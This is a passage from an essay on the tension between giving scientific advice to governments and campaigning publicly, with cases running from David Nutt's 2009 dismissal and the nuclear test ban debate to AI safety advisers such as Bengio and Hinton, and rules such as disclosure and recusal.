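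Alan Johnson, who had replaced Smith as Home Secretary, dismissed Nutt on 30 October 2009, soon after the lecture appeared in print. "I cannot have public confusion between scientific advice and policy," he wrote in a letter quoted in Corbyn's *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (2009). He told Parliament that Nutt's role was "to advise rather than criticise Government policy", according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*, and the Conservative opposition supported Johnson. In a letter to *The Guardian*, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*, Johnson added that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against its policy. Nutt replied that advice and policy overlap, and that keeping scientists out of the debate would devalue their contribution.

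Nutt was right about the overlap, because the government was already asking for policy advice when it asked the council to recommend a class, and so in effect a penalty. Johnson had a better argument about working relationships. A minister who rejects one piece of advice will soon need more, and may find it hard to speak frankly to a chair who is attacking him in the newspapers.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Nutt had followed the rules. Johnson complained that Nutt had given the Home Office no notice. He later conceded that officials had known in advance about the lecture and an earlier article, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in Lib Dem Voice's *Alan Johnson rejects Evan Harris’ claim that he misled MPs over Nutt*. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which published the lecture and so had an interest in defending it, maintained that the Home Office had cleared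 the text and that Nutt spoke as a professor at Imperial College. But listeners could easily have missed that he was speaking as a professor, because he used "we" for both the council and his own research team.

*Government seeks to patch up relations with scientists* (Corbyn, 2009) reported that two of the council's 31 members resigned in protest, and three more followed after meeting Johnson on 10 November. Civitas' *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt’s Resignation?* (2009) had rejected the claim that the dismissal would deter scientists from advising governments. The government did lose existing advisers over the dismissal, though the resignations don't prove that it deterred new recruits.

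### The principles of 2010

The dispute led the government to write down what independent advisers may say. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government* (2009) proposed only two limits: advisers should protect confidential material and make clear whether they are speaking for their committee or themselves. The House of Commons science committee wanted the new principles in the Ministerial Code, the rules on ministers' conduct, according to UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009).

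The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) let advisers publish their research, talk to the press and explain their advice publicly, even when it appears to contradict government policy. Advisers should say in what capacity they are speaking, and should respect the government's democratic mandate to consider more than science. Ministers should not reject advice before it is published, and should explain their reasons when they do not follow it.

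The government dropped the draft's call for ministers and advisers to "work together to reach a shared position", but added that neither should act to undermine "mutual trust". Times Higher Education's *'Mutual trust' a matter of principle for scientists* (2010) reports that scientists' groups were divided over this. Polly Taylor, a veterinary anaesthetist, left the drugs council over the principles after nine years, according to Chemistry World's *Rules for treatment of scientific advice in UK government unsatisfactory*. Ministers could dismiss an adviser for breaking the trust rule, which she told The Independent would be a "purely subjective judgement".

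Her objection is a good one. The principles would have allowed Nutt's lecture, but Johnson could still have dismissed Nutt by saying he no longer trusted him. The principles also exclude civil servants and other employed advisers, so staff scientists at the AI Security Institute can't rely on them.

### Scientists for and against a nuclear test ban

In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal for a complete ban on nuclear tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, opposed a ban.

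Much of the argument was about cheating, because the American government thought an arms treaty was worthless unless each side could check on the other. The historian of science Kai-Henrik Barth explains that in 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to detect small underground explosions. They settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which still allowed underground tests.

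When the Senate considered that treaty, Teller testified against it, while Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, testified in favour. The historian Paul Rubinson concluded that relying on scientific expertise had weakened the supporters' case, because equally qualified scientists questioned whether a ban would work or was worth having. In his view, this damaged both the treaty and scientists' public image as objective experts. A reader's comment on Leicht's 2025 essay on AI politics, *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, quotes Rubinson's abstract.

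Rubinson's abstract doesn't measure that damage. Senators would also have been worse informed if they had heard only one side. The scientists' standing probably suffered because they testified as experts on two different questions. Seismologists could estimate the smallest explosion their instruments would detect. But Teller and Bradbury had no special authority on the political question of whether America should accept the risk of missing a smaller one.

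Rubinson also found that scientists who wanted a ban for moral reasons had to support the nuclear deterrent before officials would listen to them. So an adviser can gain influence by keeping quiet about what worries her most, and people who advise on AI face the same temptation.

### Bengio and Hinton

Bengio was already a campaigner when governments made him an adviser. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and in July he urged American senators to regulate AI. In November Britain chose him to chair the international assessment. In August 2024 he, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues supported a Californian safety bill, which they called the bare minimum for effective regulation. Governor Newsom later vetoed it. The UN General Assembly appointed Bengio to its panel in 2026, and the American objections to that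 panel did not concern his campaigning.

Some campaigners think Bengio says too little as an adviser. When his team published a short update to its report in October 2025, Connor Leahy, an entrepreneur who campaigns against superintelligence, complained of the "complete absence (even downplay)" of superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, quotes this as an example of experts censoring themselves. It is a poor example, because Bengio left his opinion out of the update but didn't hide it. That same month he signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The full report of February 2026 did discuss loss of control.

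Bengio's position is easier to defend than Nutt's, because his report recommends no specific policy, so he isn't using his role as chair to fight a government that rejected his advice. But he is ultimately responsible for how the report describes the evidence, and legislators may use that evidence to decide on laws he supports. In 2025 he also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safer AI and takes money from donors who worry about the same dangers. Even someone who trusts Bengio completely could want other experts to check the passages that affect his campaigns or his nonprofit.

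Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could, he wrote, "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". He has since spoken to politicians in Britain and the United States, but he doesn't chair an official assessment, so they can treat him as an outside witness with strong opinions. In 2024 he told the BBC he had also advised people in Downing Street that a universal basic income was a good idea. He may be right, but that is a question for economists and voters, and his Nobel Prize in physics gives him no special authority on it.

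As in 1963, there are eminent scientists on the other side. Yann LeCun opposed the Californian bill and thinks fears of extinction are unfounded. He shared the Turing Award, a computing prize, with Bengio and Hinton, so a legislator can't use the award to decide which of the three to believe.

### The case for campaigning

ControlAI, a campaign group, believes that politicians won't act on AI risk until someone explains it to them. One of its policy advisers met more than 70 members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025, and described the meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025). She estimated that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. An MP typically had three to five staff, who mostly dealt with constituents' problems. Several of the politicians told her that technology companies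 often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

One in three of the politicians she met gave public support to ControlAI's statement, which acknowledges a risk of extinction and calls for regulation of the most advanced AI systems. By February 2026 the group counted more than 100 supporters. These are the campaign's own figures, and they don't show how many politicians it persuaded. Those who accept such a meeting are probably more interested than average, and they risk little by signing a statement.

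Her account also shows why campaigners need scientists. If she tells an MP that AI could cause extinction, she has to prove it, and she admits that she lacks the authority to do so alone. So she begins with a 2023 statement in which AI scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, and the heads of AI companies called reducing that risk a global priority. The signatories did not call for any particular law in it. ControlAI wants developers to need a licence to train any model that takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it wants a regulator with the power to ban superintelligence. An MP may not notice that the scientists' statement does not endorse these proposals.

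*The current bottleneck* argues that governments already have enough good ideas and lack the political will to use them. Its author runs a think tank that would benefit if donors agreed, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The essay estimates that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. It also cites Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, which counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

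The essay's best evidence of self-censorship comes from the author's own experience. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for international limits on AI, wrote a joint submission that named no specific risk. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA declined to sign the submission, although it had once removed the page about risks from its own website. The essay also reports a search of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation, only one of which contained the word "takeover". That is weaker evidence, because most of those organisations may not have been worried about a takeover.

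Self-censorship does more harm in an adviser than in a campaigner. A campaigner can reasonably begin with the point most likely to interest her listener. But if an adviser thinks a catastrophe is likely and leaves that out to seem respectable, the minister doesn't get the judgement he asked for. An outsider can't easily tell whether a scientist says little about extinction for this reason or because she has no evidence for a stronger claim.

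More briefings may not lead to much action either. The essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that advocates have to repeat themselves. If so, many of the politicians who signed ControlAI's statement after one 45-minute briefing were probably already sympathetic. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* warns that better information won't always make officials care more. It suggests policies that reduce AI risk and also serve officials' other goals, as long as advocates don't misstate what the policies are for.

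### The case for keeping the roles apart

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks campaigning has made it harder for experts to advise. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he credits briefings by leading experts with persuading Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, to hold the Bletchley summit and found an AI safety institute. In 2023 politicians were aware that they knew little about AI. By 2025 many had formed their own opinions, and their aides could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on the Californian bill.

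In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht criticises many safety organisations for stating what leading scientists agree on while also developing policies, lobbying officials for them and campaigning in public. The organisations hope the scientists' reputation will help the campaign, but Leicht thinks opponents just as often use the campaign's most contentious ideas to dismiss the scientists as "biased doomers". The organisations also have similar views and share a few large donors, so one group's mistake can hurt the others. Even policy research can attract attacks. Senator Ted Cruz portrayed GovAI, a British research centre, as a foreign agent because of its work on American policy.

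Leicht wants different organisations to do different jobs and to disagree in public when they have real disagreements. In a later essay, *The Flood*, Leicht criticised an advertising campaign by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group. The campaign attacked Representative Lori Trahan over a draft that would override state AI laws. The advertisements mentioned murders and school shootings but not what the draft would do for AI safety. If a scientist has advised such a group, Trahan's colleagues may remember the advertisements when they read the scientist's evidence.

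*The current bottleneck* replies that AI policy is already partisan, so silence won't protect anyone. Leicht partly agrees, since he expects opponents to find ammunition whatever the experts do. The experiments on advocacy support Leicht mainly on party politics, where scientists lost the most credibility. ControlAI's adviser reported that British politicians' backgrounds affected briefings more than their parties did, so the problem may be worse in America. Since Leicht's first two essays appeared in February 2025, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for slower development, which makes it harder to portray caution as the view of a few activists but easier to portray it as industry lobbying.

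An expert who never campaigns can still look like a campaigner because of who pays her. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to AI safety, was funding, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from AI's present harms and towards rules that suited large AI companies, some of which had ties to the foundation. Horizon and the foundation denied steering the fellows. That December Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to fund another group of congressional AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

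These reports showed who paid the fellows, but not that any fellow had changed a bill to please a donor. Congressional offices are short of technical staff and have good reasons to accept free help. But a fellow drafts questions and briefings from inside the office, where outsiders may take her for a neutral member of staff. Voters therefore need to know who funds her even more than who funds ControlAI, which openly asks for a particular law.

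### Rules for holding two roles

Advisers and governments can choose from several rules, and each deals with a different part of the problem:

| Rule | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclose funding and views** | Officials can take an adviser's interests into account | They have to guess how much those interests matter |
| **Separate findings from recommendations** | Readers can accept the findings and reject the policy | The same name appears on both documents |
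| **Recusal, or stepping aside from a question** | An adviser can't influence a judgement from which she would gain | The panel loses an expert on that question |
| **Leave one role before taking another** | Nobody has to serve two employers at once | Her past statements still affect how people see her |

Disclosure is the easiest of these rules to follow, and it suits the early warners among the experts on electromagnetic fields, who wanted advisers to reveal their preferences. Naming the funder in every briefing the congressional fellows wrote would have solved much of the problem with them. Disclosure works less well when the same few donors support most of a field, because an official who wants a second opinion may find that the next expert discloses the same donor.

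Bengio followed the second rule in October 2025, when he published the update with his team and separately supported a ban. Nutt's lecture shows how easily the two roles can mix. He spoke as a professor, but presented the council's findings, his own ranking and his criticism of ministers in one text. The UK government's *Code of practice for scientific advisory committees and councils* (2021) asks committees to be clear about their role before they start work, but this would help only if the government also says whether it wants findings or a recommendation.

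Recusal works best when the conflict is narrow. If Bengio's panel assessed a safety method that LawZero was developing, he could leave that passage to someone else. But he couldn't recuse himself from the whole subject of loss of control without giving up much of his job as chair. Recusal is also a poor remedy for strong opinions. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy distinguishes between interests a person could gain from and views she sincerely holds, and treats sincere views as a bias to balance with other members' views. A panel that excluded everyone with a firm opinion on AI risk would lose many of the people who have studied it most.

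A chair needs stricter rules than an ordinary member, because the public tends to assume the chair speaks for the whole committee. The British principles of 2010 also give chairs particular responsibility for keeping communication with ministers open. A government could reasonably let members campaign in their own names while asking the chair not to campaign on any decision the committee is advising on. It should set this rule before appointing the chair, so that a minister can't make it up later in response to a speech he dislikes.

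Leaving one role before taking up another separates the two most clearly. After he left Google, Hinton no longer had to consider its interests, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds before he studied the fallout from nuclear tests. But people who move from advocacy to advising still have a public record of the positions they took. Fei-Fei Li had publicly opposed the Californian bill less than two months before Newsom vetoed it and asked her to help lead his expert group. The group nevertheless recommended protection for whistleblowers, which the bill had included, so an adviser's record doesn't always predict her advice.

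The government also loses expertise when an adviser leaves. In January 2010 Nutt set up an independent committee on drugs, and some of the scientists who had resigned from the official council joined him. They could now criticise drug policy freely, but they no longer advised ministers through the council.
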